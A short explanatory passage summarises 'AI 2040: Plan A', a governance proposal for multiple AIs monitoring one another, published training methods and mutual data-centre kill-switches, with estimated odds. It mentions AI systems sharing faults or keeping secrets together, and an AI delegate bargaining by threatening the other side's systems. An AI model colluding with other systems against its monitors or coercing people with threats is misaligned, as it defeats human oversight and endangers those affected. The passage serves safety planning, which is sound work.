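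*AI 2040: Plan A* proposes keeping many AI systems rather than one. It would let several companies in several countries reach similar levels of ability, have independently trained AIs monitor one another, and require laboratories to publish how they train their models. These measures would make it harder to hide the origin of a shared fault or to keep a secret among so many systems. But if every laboratory copied the best published methods, the systems might become more alike and more likely to share faults.

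If the agreement collapsed, the plan would also have countries destroy the computing power built after it was made. Each country could hold a switch that disabled the other's new data centres, or they could put the data centres in third countries, such as Mongolia for American ones and Canada for Chinese ones. A delegate that valued this hardware would have a reason to keep relations calm. But a delegate that could persuade its government to use the switch could bargain by threatening the systems on the other side. The plan gives a 5–20% chance that anything like it happens. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.
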